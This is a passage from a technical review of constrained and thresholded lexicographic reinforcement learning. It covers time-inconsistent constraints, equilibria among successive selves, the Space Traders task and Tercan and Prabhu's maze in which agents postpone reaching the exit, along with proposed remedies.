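V(s, ℓ) = max over u and ℓ′ of ( r(s, u) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, u) V(s′, ℓ′(s′)) ),

subject to d(s, u) + Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, u) ℓ′(s′) ≤ ℓ.

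This agent divides its allowance among the possible next states before it knows which one will occur, whereas the toll driver subtracts what he has paid. From x, chain 1 needs a limit of at least 20% and y needs at least 5%. The average of the two may not exceed 12.5%, so the limits must be exactly 20% for chain 1 and 5% for y.

Chow and Pavone also give a formula for the next limit, which is the current limit plus the risk from the new state minus the risk from the old one, both under the optimal plan. For y, this is 12.5% + 5% − 12.5% = 5%. The formula requires the optimal plan, so it shows how the limits change but can't be used to find the plan.

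They apply the method to the lottery with ε = 0.1 and report that a person should save after both outcomes, with an average enjoyment of 12. This is a mistake, because their own equation allows a limit of 100% after a win and 20% after a loss, since 0.1 × 100% + 0.9 × 20% = 28%. The winner then squanders, and the average enjoyment is 0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 10 = 14. The carried allowance makes the plan consistent but does not remove Chong and colleagues' objection, because the winner squanders under the consistent plan.

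The method also needs more computation. The agent has to choose limits for all possible next states at once, and *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this makes a single Bellman update as hard as the knapsack problem, where the goal is to pack the most valuable items into a bag of limited capacity. The paper uses rounding to find approximate solutions. The agent also gives up a fixed safety standard. Its plan is consistent only under limits that change along the way, so a person at y cannot tell from the original 12.5% what the agent will accept there.

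Haviv recommends requiring a policy to meet the limit in practically every run instead of on average. A policy that meets the limit from x must then also meet it from every state it may reach. In the lottery example, this rules out squandering and the yacht, whatever the chance of winning.

Ross and Varadarajan (1989), in *Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints*, showed that the two kinds of limit are equivalent in some processes but lead to different policies in many others. Two years later, *Multichain Markov Decision Processes with a Sample Path Constraint* extended the approach to processes with separate chains. If any policy meets this long-run limit on every path, then a stationary policy, which needs no memory, can also meet it and come as close as desired to the best reward.

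But in Haviv's example no policy meets the limit on every path, because half of the runs from x enter chain 1 and spend 20% of their time in bad states whatever the agent does. The lowest limit that any policy can meet on every path is 20%, and with that limit b is best from both x and y.

A thresholded lexicographic order handles the original 12.5% limit better than a hard constraint does, because it still ranks policies that miss the threshold. If we apply the threshold of −0.125 to each run before averaging, runs in chain 1 score −0.2, and runs in chains 2 and 3 both score −0.125. From x, a and b therefore tie at an average of −0.1625, and the agent chooses b for its higher reward. They also tie from y, so the agent chooses b there too. Its choice is consistent, but the average bad time from x is 15%, which exceeds the 12.5% limit.

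This works because the percentages are shares of time within each run. If they were probabilities of a single accident, a per-run threshold of −0.125 would penalise any accident, as with the courier's collisions. The agent would then choose a from both starts because a has the lower risk.

Chong and colleagues propose a limit that covers only the consequences of decisions. The agent at y controls whether the process enters chain 2 or chain 3, but not whether it enters chain 1. So the 12.5% limit should apply to chains 2 and 3 separately and should not apply to chain 1. Action b then meets the limit and is best from both starting points.

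This gives up any limit on the total time in bad states. If chain 1 had only bad states, runs from x would spend 55% of their time in bad states, and the agent would still choose b. Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as consequences of which choice. If the agent could give up some reward at x to make chain 1 less likely, it would be partly responsible for the time spent in bad states there, but the limits on chains 2 and 3 would give it no reason to do so. An agent that makes many decisions could also use the full limit again at each one.

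*Approximate Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming with Uniform Feasibility and Optimality* (2023) considers policies that have to meet the limit from every starting state. If the requirement covers x and y, only a meets it, with 12.5% and 5% respectively. The agent then takes a from either start, so a run that starts at y earns only half of its possible reward because of the limit on runs that start elsewhere. If the requirement also covers the states in chain 1, no policy meets it.

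### An equilibrium among successive selves

Strotz's second response was to choose a plan that the agent will actually follow. Later work treats the agent at each time and state as a separate player. A plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium if no player gains by departing from it while the later players keep to it. With a fixed number of steps, one can find such a plan by working out the last player's choice first, then working backwards through each earlier player's response.

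In Haviv's example, only the player at y has a choice, and it prefers b. The equilibrium therefore matches what the agent does when it replans, which gives 15% bad time from x. Christensen and Lindensjö also require the plan to meet the limit from every player's point of view. Under that condition, Haviv's example has no equilibrium, because the player at y departs from any plan that prescribes a, and b breaks the limit for the player at x.

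Allowing random choices does not change this, because the player at y strictly prefers b and so has no reason to choose a with any probability. Bayraktar, Huang and colleagues (2023) prove in *Relaxed Equilibria for Time-Inconsistent Markov Decision Processes* that random equilibrium policies generally exist where deterministic ones may not, but the inconsistency they study comes from how the agent discounts future rewards rather than from a limit.

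Christensen and Lindensjö do find an equilibrium for their insurance company, in what they believe is the first use of this approach for an inconsistency caused by a constraint. The company wants to maximise its discounted dividends before bankruptcy, subject to a limit on the expected discounted number of dividend payments. In the solution, whenever the company's surplus reaches an upper level, it pays out enough to bring the surplus down to a lower level. A company that commits at the outset chooses levels that depend on its initial surplus, and its expected discounted number of payments equals the limit. In the equilibrium, the levels are the same for every initial surplus, but the expected discounted number of payments is below the limit if the company starts below the upper level.

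The loss is greatest when the limit is below one payment. A company that commits can still plan to pay a dividend in the distant future, because discounting makes that payment count now as only a fraction of its full amount. But when the time comes, the payment counts in full and exceeds the limit for the player who has to make it, so the only equilibrium is never to pay.

Lesmana and Pun propose a learning method for finding an equilibrium, called backward policy iteration. It improves the last decision first, then works back through the earlier ones, using estimates that link the values at different times. They prove that it stops at an equilibrium for problems with a fixed number of steps, and test it on an investment problem that trades off the average return against its variance. Their theory assumes the objective gives each plan a single number, so it does not directly cover a thresholded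 lexicographic order.

*Time Consistent Discounting* (2011) questions whether an agent should always play an equilibrium, even when one exists. A small change to Haviv's example shows how doing so can reduce the agent's reward. Suppose the agent at x can also take an exit that leads to 12% bad time and a reward of 1. If it expects to choose b at y, going on means 15% bad time on average, so it takes the exit. An agent that could commit to choosing a would go on, stay within the limit and receive an average reward of 5.

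## Space Traders: learning agents that miss the satisfying policy

In Haviv's example, the agent knows every probability in advance. In Space Traders, a small task, an agent faces the same kind of conflict while learning by trial and error. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first reported the problem, and Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley (2021) studied it further in *The impact of environmental stochasticity on value-based multiobjective reinforcement learning*. Their agent keeps a record of past rewards, which was enough to solve the toll problem. It meets the threshold in most cases, but usually with a plan that takes 37% longer than the best one.

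### A delivery and a return trip

A trader flies from a home planet to a second planet, delivers a shipment and flies back with the payment. On each leg the ship can take a direct route, where pirates may stop it, or a longer indirect route that avoids them. It can also use a teleporter, which takes no time but fails more often. A failure on either leg ends the trip.

| Leg | Route | Chance of success | Time if it succeeds | Time if it fails | Average time |
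|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward | Indirect | 1 | 12 | – | 12 |
| Outward | Direct | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Outward | Teleporter | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Return | Indirect | 1 | 10 | – | 10 |
| Return | Direct | 0.9 | 8 | 7 | 7.9 |
| Return | Teleporter | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first goal gives a reward of 1 when the ship gets home and 0 otherwise, so its expected total is the probability of a successful trip. The threshold for that probability is 0.88. The second goal is to take as little time as possible.

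There are nine deterministic stationary policies, each named here by the initials of its outbound and return routes. DI, for example, takes the direct route out and the indirect route back. It succeeds with probability 0.9, and its average time is 5.5 + 0.9 × 10 = 14.5 units because a tenth of the trips never reach the return leg.

| Policy | Chance of success | Average time | Meets the threshold |
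|---|---|---|---|
| II | 1 | 22 | Yes |
| ID | 0.9 | 19.9 | Yes |
| IT | 0.85 | 12 | No |
| DI | 0.9 | 14.5 | Yes |
| DD | 0.81 | 12.61 | No |
| DT | 0.765 | 5.5 | No |
| TI | 0.85 | 8.5 | No |
| TD | 0.765 | 6.715 | No |
| TT | 0.7225 | 0 | No |

Three policies are satisfying, and DI is the fastest, so it is optimal under the objective. The threshold allows one direct flight but not two, and the direct route saves more time on the way out. ID is just as safe as DI but takes 5.4 units longer, so it would be the wrong choice under any weighting of safety and time.

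All this assumes that the threshold applies to the expected total. As with the courier's collisions, a threshold applied to each run would require certain success, which only II guarantees.

### Working back from the second planet

The agent uses a form of thresholded lexicographic Q-learning with uncapped values. It adds the rewards collected so far to its estimates of future rewards before it filters the actions.

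Vamplew and colleagues made one change to this record, so that the agent adds up the average reward of each action it has taken instead of the reward it actually received. They illustrate the reason with a task where the first step gives a reward of 1 or 3 at random towards the first goal's threshold of 4.4. An agent that counts the actual reward makes a cautious choice after a 1 and a bolder one after a 3, and averages 5 on the second goal. An agent that counts the average reward of 2 always makes the same choice. It averages 4.5 on the first goal, which meets the threshold, and 6 on the second.

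The change works in that task because chance affects only the rewards. In Space Traders, chance also decides whether the ship reaches the second planet at all, and the agent learns the wrong plan in two steps:

1. At the second planet, the agent has collected nothing towards the first goal, whichever way it came. The three routes home succeed with probabilities 1, 0.9 and 0.85. The teleporter fails the test against 0.88 and the other two routes pass. The direct route is faster, so the agent learns to fly back directly.
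2. At the home planet, the agent's estimates now assume a direct return. The chance of success is 0.9 if it flies out indirectly, 0.81 if it flies out directly and 0.765 if it teleports. Only the indirect route passes.

The agent therefore settles on ID. It never compares ID with DI, because it has already ruled out the indirect return that DI needs.

A ship that flew out directly should face a stricter threshold at the second planet. A tenth of such trips have already failed, so the other nine tenths must meet the overall threshold of 0.88 on their own. Chong and colleagues' formula therefore raises the threshold there to 0.88/0.9, or about 0.978, which only the indirect route home meets. After an indirect outward flight, the threshold is still 0.88. The agent's record also includes time, so it can tell which way it came. But the time already spent adds the same amount to every route home,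 and the success total is 0 after either outward flight, so the agent chooses the same route home in both cases.

ID is also the equilibrium among successive selves. An agent that set out on DI and then replanned with the same threshold would fly directly both ways and get home only 81% of the time, which is below the threshold. The learner avoids this by following ID, but its journey takes longer.

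Vamplew and colleagues found the same difficulty described in a 2007 planning report by Bryce, Cushing and Kambhampati, and they say researchers in their own field had largely overlooked the report. Its example works like the lottery. The best plan uses a low-cost option in a branch reached with probability 0.2, although that option would fail the threshold by itself. A learner that tests each state separately rejects it.

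### What the agents learned

Vamplew and colleagues trained the agent 20 times, for 20,000 trips each time. They report that it ended with ID in 12 runs, II in four, IT in two and DI in one, which adds up to 19 runs, not 20. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment in *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* and got ID in 13 runs, II in four, IT in two and DI in one.

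With exact values, the agent would learn ID every time. The other outcomes come from errors in its estimates. The learning rate was 0.01, so after each trip the agent moves an estimate one hundredth of the way towards the result. The direct route home has a true success rate of 0.9. When the estimate is at 0.9, a success raises it by about 0.001 and a failure lowers it by about 0.009. Three failures in a row lower it to 0.873, which is below the threshold of 0.88. In the long run the estimate varies around 0.9 with a standard deviation of about 0.021, so it is below the threshold roughly a sixth of the time.

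Errors late in training can become permanent. In one training run that Vamplew and colleagues describe, the estimate for the direct route home fell below the threshold after about 13,500 trips. By then the agent was exploring very little, so it rarely tried that route again, the estimate never recovered, and the agent ended with policy II.

A similar error appeared in the task with random payments. One of the 20 agents estimated the average first payment at 1.891 instead of 2. The best choice therefore seemed to total 4.391, just short of 4.4, so the agent learned a different one.

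When an agent has a single goal, small errors in its value estimates do little harm. If an error of 0.5 makes it prefer the wrong action, that action is at most 0.5 worse. In the journal version of their article, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2025) give an example in which a threshold makes such an error much more harmful. One action is worth (10, 5) and another (8.5, 6). The user's utility is the second number, minus 100 if the first is below the threshold. (The article prints the threshold as 0.88, but the example only works with a value such as 8.8.) If the agent overestimates the 8.5 by 0.5, it chooses that action, expecting a utility of 6, and gets −94. The other action would have given 5.

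To separate the two problems, Ding and colleagues repeated the training with a learning rate that fell steadily to zero, which lets the estimates settle. With the noise removed, all 20 agents learned the same policy, ID, which is not the best one.

### Three remedies and two altered tasks

Ding and colleagues tried three remedies: new rewards, extra statistics, and a choice among whole policies. They also changed the task in two ways to see whether a remedy that worked on Space Traders would work elsewhere. One version adds a third state, which delays the consequences of a failed direct flight. The other swaps the times of the two legs, so ID becomes the best policy. The table gives the results out of 20 training runs per setting.

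| Method | Task | Best policy | Learned it, constant rate | Learned it, falling rate | Ended below the threshold, constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | Original | DI | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| New rewards | Original | DI | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| New rewards | Third state | DI | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Extra statistics | Original | DI | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| Extra statistics | Swapped times | ID | 0 | 0 | 5 |
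| Whole policies | Original | DI | 14 | 20 | 3 |
| Whole policies | Swapped times | ID | 13 | 19 | 4 |
| Whole policies | Third state | DI | 10 | 20 | 7 |

With a constant learning rate, 34 of the 160 training runs ended with a policy that misses the threshold, but none did with a falling rate. So in these tasks the state-by-state test made the agent take more time, while the noise made it violate the safety goal. Most of the violations were small, since 32 of the 34 policies had a success rate of 0.85.

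A falling learning rate is easy to use in a task this small, but less suitable for an agent that must keep adapting to a changing environment. Ding and colleagues also expect worse errors when a neural network estimates the values, because the network adds its own errors.

### New rewards

The first remedy changes the reward but not the agent. A failed trip gives −1 instead of 0, and a successful trip still gives 1. The threshold becomes 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × (−1) = 0.76.

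The agent's record now reflects its outward route. After a direct flight out, the average reward so far is −0.1. A direct flight back is worth 0.8, which brings the sum to 0.7, below the threshold. An indirect flight back is worth 1, which brings the sum to 0.9, enough to meet the threshold. The agent therefore correctly chooses the indirect flight back, and with a falling learning rate it learned DI in all 20 training runs.

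But the record is only approximate. A failure on the way out lowers the agent's total by 2, because the agent incurs a penalty of 1 and misses a payment of 1, but the record counts only the penalty. With a threshold of 0.79 on the chance of success, or 0.58 on the new scale, this error would lead to the wrong plan even in the original task. The best policy would then be TI, which takes 8.5 units. After teleporting out, however, the agent has a record of −0.15, so a direct return brings the sum to 0.65 and passes the threshold, although this combination succeeds only 76.5% of the time. Since the agent expects to return that way, it rejects the teleporter at the home planet. It rejects the direct route for a similar reason and ends up with IT, which takes 12 units.

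Ding and colleagues use the third state to show a more basic weakness. With that state, the penalty for a failed direct flight no longer comes with the outward action. A ship that reaches the second planet therefore has an average recorded reward of 0 whether it came directly or indirectly, and the agent goes back to ID. A designer could look for rewards that suit this task too, but would need to know in advance where the risks lie and when their consequences appear.

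### Statistics about the other trips

The second remedy gives the agent information about trips that went differently. Ding and colleagues call the method multi-objective stochastic state Q-learning, or MOSS. For each state, the agent estimates the share p of trips that reach it and the average total Eₛ of those trips. It also estimates the average total E of all trips. The average for the trips that miss the state is then

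E′ = (E − p Eₛ) / (1 − p).

If P is the average reward collected before the state and Q(a) the estimated future reward of action a, the agent scores the action by

U(a) = p (P + Q(a)) + (1 − p) E′.

This estimates the average over all trips, so the agent can compare it with the original threshold. If the ship always flies out directly, it reaches the second planet in 90% of trips, and the rest count as failures. A direct return scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and misses the threshold, while an indirect return scores 0.9 and meets it. Raising the threshold at the second planet to 0.978 would give the same result.

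With a falling learning rate, MOSS found DI in all 20 training runs on the original task and in all 20 on the task with swapped times, where ID takes 15.5 units and DI takes 18.7. Ding and colleagues explain that the statistics include exploratory trips, some of which fail on the way out, so p is below 1 even when the agent's best plan always reaches the second planet. A direct return passes only if 0.9p is at least 0.88, which requires the ship to arrive in at least about 97.8% of trips. The ship arrived less often than that, so the agent always chose the indirect return, and the best outward route was then the direct one.

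The indirect return happens to be right in the original task. A much simpler agent that always returned indirectly and learned only the outward route would also have found DI, so success on that task is weak evidence that the statistics help.

In *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022), Ding and colleagues also tried collecting the statistics in a separate phase, from the agent's current best plan only, but this failed too. One possible reason why clean statistics might not be enough is that the agent can't improve its plan by changing one flight at a time. Suppose its current plan in the swapped task is DI. Changing only the return flight to direct gives a score of 0.81, which is below the threshold. Changing only the outbound flight to indirect lengthens the trip from 18.7 to 22 units. The agent therefore keeps DI, although making both changes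 would save 3.2 units.

### Choosing a whole policy in advance

In the third remedy, the agent picks one of the nine policies before each trip and follows it to the end, so it makes no decision at the second planet. It learns only each policy's average result from the home planet, which is what the objective compares. Ding and colleagues tested this on all three tasks, and with a falling learning rate the agent found the best policy in 59 of 60 training runs.

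With a constant rate it succeeded in only 37 of 60. Since the agent makes no choice along the way, these failures must come from the estimates. In one training run, the policy DD had several lucky successes in a row, and its estimated success rate rose above 0.88 on two occasions. For a while the agent ranked DD best, although its true success rate is 0.81.

This remedy is a form of commitment and shares its drawbacks. It also needs far too many policies in larger tasks, because the number of deterministic stationary policies is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states. With three actions, ten states give 59,049 policies and twenty give about 3.5 billion. Ding and colleagues conclude that none of the three remedies is ready for real applications. They suggest letting the agent change its policy only in states where chance does not affect what happens next, which might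 reduce the number of options. This would not help in Space Traders, where both planets have risky routes.

### Other methods and what they need

An agent that chooses randomly between policies can do better than DI. Vamplew and colleagues mix TI and II, choosing TI for 65% of trips, which gives a success rate of about 0.90 and an average time of about 13.2. Choosing TI for 80% of trips would just meet the threshold of 0.88 and reduce the average time to 11.2. TI and II both return indirectly, so the agent only has to randomise on the way out. An agent that maximises a weighted sum of the two goals can find TI and II, but never DI. However, most trips in these mixtures follow TI, which has a success rate of 0.85, and trip times vary widely. Vamplew and colleagues note that some applications cannot accept such variation.

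Methods that adjust the whole policy directly also avoid the state-by-state test. They usually produce random policies, though Ding and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which such methods mostly produced deterministic ones. Ding and colleagues also discuss K-learning, which Vincent proposed in 2024 and which makes the agent's estimates depend on everything that has happened on the trip so far. K-learning finds the best policy in most training runs on the tasks from the 2021 article, but the memory it requires grows exponentially with the number of states.

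Two other recent methods address a different problem, in which the objectives apply to each run before averaging. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues prove in *Multi-Objective Categorical Deep Q-Networks* that their method is valid for this problem, and Peng and colleagues' algorithm has the same aim. In Space Traders, a threshold on each run selects II, so neither method is designed to find DI.

The evidence about learning agents is still narrow. Space Traders and its variants are counterexamples, so they show that a method can fail, but not how often it would fail in other environments. Ding and colleagues think the problem went unnoticed partly because the standard test tasks had so little randomness. In the first widely used set, three of the four tasks were fully deterministic. A newer collection has more randomness, but often only in where a run starts.

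Agents that rely on a record of past rewards also need to keep receiving rewards after they stop learning, because otherwise they can't update the record, as Vamplew and Foale (2026) point out in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*. An ordinary single-goal agent doesn't need rewards after training. This difference matters for robots, whose training may depend on thermal cameras or motion-capture equipment that isn't installed where the robot will work.

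Vamplew and Foale suggest training a model to predict the rewards and using its predictions in place of the actual rewards. This works well for a threshold on the expected total, since the agent already records average rewards. A predicted average can mislead the agent when the objective applies to each run. In their example, the agent's utility is the smaller of its two totals. The first step pays (4, 0) or (0, 4) at random, and the second lets the agent choose either payment. An agent that sees the first payment chooses the other one and always gets a utility of 4. An agent that has only the predicted average of (2, 2) guesses wrong half the time, so its average utility is 2. A different first action guarantees (3, 3), so an agent that won't see its rewards after deployment should take that action. To learn this, it has to train with the predicted rewards from the start.

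## A maze in which the agent never reaches the goal

In Space Traders, the learner chose a slow plan because some flights fail. Tercan and Prabhu describe a worse failure in a small deterministic maze. Depending on the threshold, thresholded lexicographic Q-learning either ignores the second objective or gives the agent no incentive to reach the exit.

### Two routes to the exit

| Row | Left | Middle | Right |
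|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Free | Exit | Free |
| Centre | Penalty | Penalty | Free |
| Bottom | Free | Start | Free |

The agent moves one cell up, down, left or right, and stays where it is if it hits the outer wall. The first goal is to reach the exit, which ends the run and gives a reward of 1. The second goal is to avoid the penalty cells, which each give a reward of -5.

The straight route takes two steps and crosses a penalty cell. The detour goes right, up, up and left, which takes four steps but avoids any penalty. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward on the second step is worth 0.9 and a reward on the fourth is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. (These figures are illustrative; Tercan and Prabhu's argument uses symbols.) If the threshold is 0.7, both routes meet it, and the detour is better on the second objective.

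In this maze, a threshold on the discounted reward works like a deadline. A plan that reaches the exit on the fifth step has a discounted reward of only 0.9⁴ = 0.656, so a threshold of 0.7 requires the agent to reach the exit within four steps.

The capped recursion from the donkey example does not find the detour. Only the move into the exit brings a reward, so only that move can score 0.7, the threshold. At the start, moving up scores 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 and moving right scores 0.9³ × 0.7 = 0.51. Neither reaches the threshold, so the first goal keeps full priority and the agent walks through the penalty cell. Lowering the threshold lowers all the scores in proportion, so it does not change the agent's choice. The second goal affects only the choice between equally short routes. From the bottom right corner, for example, there are three shortest routes, and the agent takes the one without a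 penalty.

Without discounting, every move scores the full threshold because the exit can still be reached afterward, so the agent has no reason to go there. The courier that always waits is in the same position.

### A deadline that restarts at every step

In his thesis, Tercan also considers the variant with uncapped values. The value of a move is then what the agent would get by making that move and then taking the shortest route to the exit. At the start, moving up is worth 0.9, pushing down against the wall 0.81, and moving left or right 0.729.

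| Threshold | Moves that pass at the start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.81 | Up, or none | The agent goes straight through a penalty cell |
| Above 0.729 and up to 0.81 | Up and down | The agent pushes against the bottom wall for ever |
| 0.729 or below | All four | The agent makes any penalty-free move and may never arrive |

With a threshold of 0.8, pushing against the wall meets the threshold because it wastes only one step, after which the agent could still take the straight route. Pushing also avoids the penalty, so the agent prefers it to moving up. One step later the agent is in the same cell with the same values, so it pushes again. It never reaches the goal, so its actual total is 0 rather than the 0.81 it estimated.

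With a threshold of 0.7, for which the detour is best, every move in the maze meets the threshold. An agent that broke ties at random would reach the exit after 46 steps on average, with an expected discounted total of about 0.12. An agent that always broke ties the same way might never reach it. Tercan describes a circular region around the exit in which all moves are acceptable, so the first objective gives an agent inside it no incentive to reach the exit.

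No other threshold produces the detour. To take it, the agent would have to accept a move worth γ³ at the start and reject a push worth γ against the wall in the top right cell. Since γ is greater than γ³, any threshold low enough to allow the move also allows the push.

The values are over-optimistic because each is calculated as if the agent will pursue the first goal from the next step onwards. At the next step, the agent again uses the spare time for the second goal, relying on values calculated in the same way. The four-step limit for reaching the exit restarts after each move, so the agent postpones the exit indefinitely.

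A planner that knows the maze can also fail to reach the exit if it replans with the same threshold. Suppose it starts the detour and reaches the bottom right corner, three steps from the exit. The original plan is still among the best, so there is no reversal like the one in Haviv's example. But wasting a step and then continuing also meets the threshold without a penalty, so the two plans tie. The planner can therefore keep wasting steps and never reach the exit, even though each choice is among the best when it is made. If standing still earned a small reward, the planner would strictly prefer to delay.

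Tracking the remaining allowance fixes this. The rule for discounted totals from the toll example divides the threshold by 0.9 after each step without a reward, so it rises from 0.7 to 0.778, 0.864 and 0.960. These four thresholds allow at most four, three, two and one remaining steps, respectively. In the top right cell, only the move into the exit meets 0.960. If the state includes the current threshold, ordinary backward planning finds the detour. Tercan considers thresholds that rise towards the exit, but objects that choosing them would take the user a lot of work and make thresholds less intuitive. The rule sets them automatically, but it requires a larger state.

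### A fixed slack needs a discount factor below 0.62

Another option is to accept every move whose value is within some slack δ of the best move in that state, as Li and Czarnecki did for driving. To take the detour and finish it, the agent needs a slack that meets two conditions:

- In the top right cell, the agent must reject the push against the wall. The push is worth γ and the move into the exit is worth 1, so δ < 1 − γ.
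- At the start, the agent must accept the move right. This move is worth γ³ and the move up is worth γ, so δ ≥ γ − γ³ = γ(1 − γ)(1 + γ).

Both can hold only if γ(1 − γ)(1 + γ) < 1 − γ. Dividing by 1 − γ gives γ + γ² < 1, so γ must be below (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.62. With γ = 0.9, the slack would have to be at least 0.171 and below 0.1. With γ = 0.6, a slack of at least 0.384 but below 0.4 works, but a reward ten steps away counts for only 0.6% of its value. Tercan and Prabhu add that the discount factor is normally a fixed part of the task, set close to 1.

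The condition is necessary but not sufficient. At the start, pushing down against the wall has value γ², which is more than the γ³ for moving right. So any slack that allows the detour also allows the agent to stay at the start forever, whatever the discount factor.

A relative slack η, which accepts any move worth at least 1 − η times the best, has the same problem. A delay of k steps multiplies the value by γᵏ, so the slack must be at least 1 − γᵏ to allow it. (Tercan and Prabhu print the condition as η > γᵏ, which does not follow from their definition.) With γ = 0.9, the detour requires a slack of at least 0.19, which also allows a wasted step, since that requires only 0.1. Replacing the reward at the exit with a penalty of 1 for every earlier step does not help either, because without discounting the detour adds 2 to the total penalty and a wasted step adds only 1.

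Li and Czarnecki warn that their method suits only problems that tolerate small local imperfections. One push against the wall of the maze is such an imperfection because it loses a tenth of the value, but repeating it loses all of the value. The tolerance that Skalse and colleagues require would have to be less than 0.081 in this maze, and the agent would then follow the strict order through the penalty cell.

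### Equal detours at different distances

Postponement stops if the second objective also gives the agent a reason to finish. A single threshold or slack still has a subtler defect, which Tercan and Prabhu illustrate with a maze three columns wide and eleven rows high. The start is at the bottom of the middle column and the exit is at the top. Four of the rows between them contain penalty cells. In the lowest and highest of the four, the penalty is 5 per cell and the only gap is on the right. In the other two, the penalty is 4 per cell and the only gap is on the left.

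Leaving the middle column to avoid a penalty and then returning adds two steps, wherever the agent does it. A natural compromise is to avoid the penalties of 5 and accept those of 4. With γ = 0.9, the main routes compare as follows.

| Route | Steps | Discounted value | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight up | 10 | 0.387 | 18 |
| Avoid only the penalties of 5 | 12 | 0.314 | 8 |
| Avoid all but the first penalty | 14 | 0.254 | 5 |
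| Avoid every penalty | 16 | 0.206 | 0 |

Suppose the second goal also includes a small undiscounted penalty for every step, which gives the agent an incentive to finish. With a threshold of 0.3, the compromise is the best plan from the start. But every cell in the maze is within 11 steps of the exit, so with uncapped values every move meets the threshold. The agent therefore avoids all four rows of penalties and takes 16 steps. Its value from the start is 0.206, below the threshold.

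Raising the threshold to 0.33 blocks the sidestep at the start but none of the later ones. The agent incurs the first penalty of 5 and avoids both penalties of 4, the opposite of the desired behaviour. A uniform threshold can't permit an early detour and block an equal one later, because the values rise as the agent approaches the exit.

A fixed slack has the opposite bias. A two-step delay reduces discounted value by 0.074 at the start, but by 0.171 in the middle column just below the last row of penalties. A slack large enough for the late detour therefore also allows the earlier ones. Two rows lower, for example, the delay reduces discounted value by only 0.139, so the agent will detour there to avoid a penalty of 4. A relative slack allows either all two-step detours or none.

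Tercan and Prabhu conclude that none of these methods can find the compromise, but a fixed slack can find it in this maze. Their inequality for a fixed slack holds for an agent in the middle column. Both rows with penalties of 5 have their gap on the right, so an agent that steps right at the start and stays there passes both. With a slack of 0.08 and the small penalty for each step, the agent takes exactly the 12-step compromise. The inequality still rules out a fixed slack wherever the agent must take a late detour and refuse an earlier one.

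### Which goals can be combined

Tercan and Prabhu organise these failures by type of goal. A goal is constrained if it has a threshold and unconstrained otherwise. An endpoint goal gives rewards only when the run ends, while a path goal also gives some along the way. With a terminating goal, the agent has an incentive to end the run, because a run that never ends scores worse than one that does. In the small maze, reaching the exit is a terminating endpoint goal. Avoiding penalty cells is a non-terminating path goal, since an agent that stands still incurs no penalty.

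| Constrained goal | Unconstrained goal | Result for TLQ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint | Terminating | Worked | Deep Sea Treasure |
| Endpoint, non-terminating | Not specified | Worked | Urban driving |
| Path | Not specified | Failed | Toll budget |
| Endpoint, terminating | Non-terminating | Failed | Small maze |

In Deep Sea Treasure, the agent still heads for a treasure when the first goal no longer gives it a reason to, because its second goal is to finish quickly. Postponement does no harm under a non-terminating endpoint goal, which penalises a bad ending such as a crash, because an agent that never crashes has achieved the goal.

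Tercan expects the method to fail on many other problems of the types where it has worked. One example is the longer maze with a penalty for each step. Like Deep Sea Treasure, it has an endpoint goal and a terminating goal, but the agent still misses the threshold. The classification therefore helps predict postponement, but it does not guarantee that the method will work on a task.

### Repairs that did not work

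Since over-optimistic values cause the postponement, Tercan and Prabhu first tried basing the values on what the agent actually does. They replaced Q-learning with SARSA, which updates each estimate using the action the agent takes next instead of the best one. SARSA's convergence guarantee requires the agent to eventually always choose the action with the highest estimate. A thresholded agent does not do this, because it gives up some value on the first goal whenever both actions are above the threshold. In Tercan and Prabhu's experiments, the policy kept oscillating.

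They then changed how the agent chooses actions. Their "cyclic action selection" gives the second goal its own threshold or slack, then uses the first goal again to choose among the remaining moves. This works in the top right cell of the small maze, because neither pushing against the wall nor entering the exit incurs a penalty, and entering the exit is better for the first goal.

At the start, however, the same rule picks the wrong move, and no setting makes the agent take the detour. If the second goal's filter removes the move up, the best remaining move for the first goal is to push down against the wall, worth 0.81, and the agent never leaves. If the filter keeps the move up, the agent goes through the penalty cell. Tercan and Prabhu report that the method was highly sensitive to its two thresholds, which interact in complicated ways, and that it did not solve the problem of the longer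 maze.

### Informed targets

A third variant, "informed targets", estimates the first goal's value by assuming that the agent will next take whichever acceptable action is best for the second goal. This removes the false assumption that the agent will go to the exit as quickly as possible, but the estimates may never converge.

The top right cell shows why. Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the agent breaks ties in favour of pushing right against the wall.

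1. While the agent plans to enter the exit, a push is worth 0.9, since it only delays the exit by one step. It meets the threshold, ties on penalties and becomes the agent's choice.
2. The value of a push now depends on pushing again. Successive updates lower it to 0.81, 0.729 and 0.656.
3. At 0.656 the push fails the threshold, so the agent plans to enter the exit again. The value of a push returns to 0.9, and the cycle starts over.

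There is no stable answer with a fixed action. If the agent chooses the push, its value falls until the push is unacceptable, and if the agent rejects the push, its value rises until the push is acceptable again. (A random choice could be stable. If the agent pushed with probability 0.74, a push would be worth exactly 0.7.)

Tercan and Prabhu add a buffer to the filter used in the updates, so that the values can oscillate without changing the agent's policy. The quality of the final policy then depends on the initial estimates. They describe the method only for two goals, and it can't permit a detour in one part of the longer maze and refuse an equal one elsewhere. They still count it among their working solutions because it deals with the agent's failure to reach the exit.

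### Adjusting the whole policy

Their main proposal replaces the test of individual actions with a policy gradient method. This method represents the policy by adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network, and estimates how a small change in them would affect the expected total from the start. The gradient is the direction of change that increases the total fastest. A policy that pushes against the wall forever has a total of 0 for reaching the exit, so this method doesn't count postponement as success.

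REINFORCE, one of the simplest such methods, makes the actions in successful runs more likely. Tercan and Prabhu's version, Lexicographic REINFORCE, repeats four steps:

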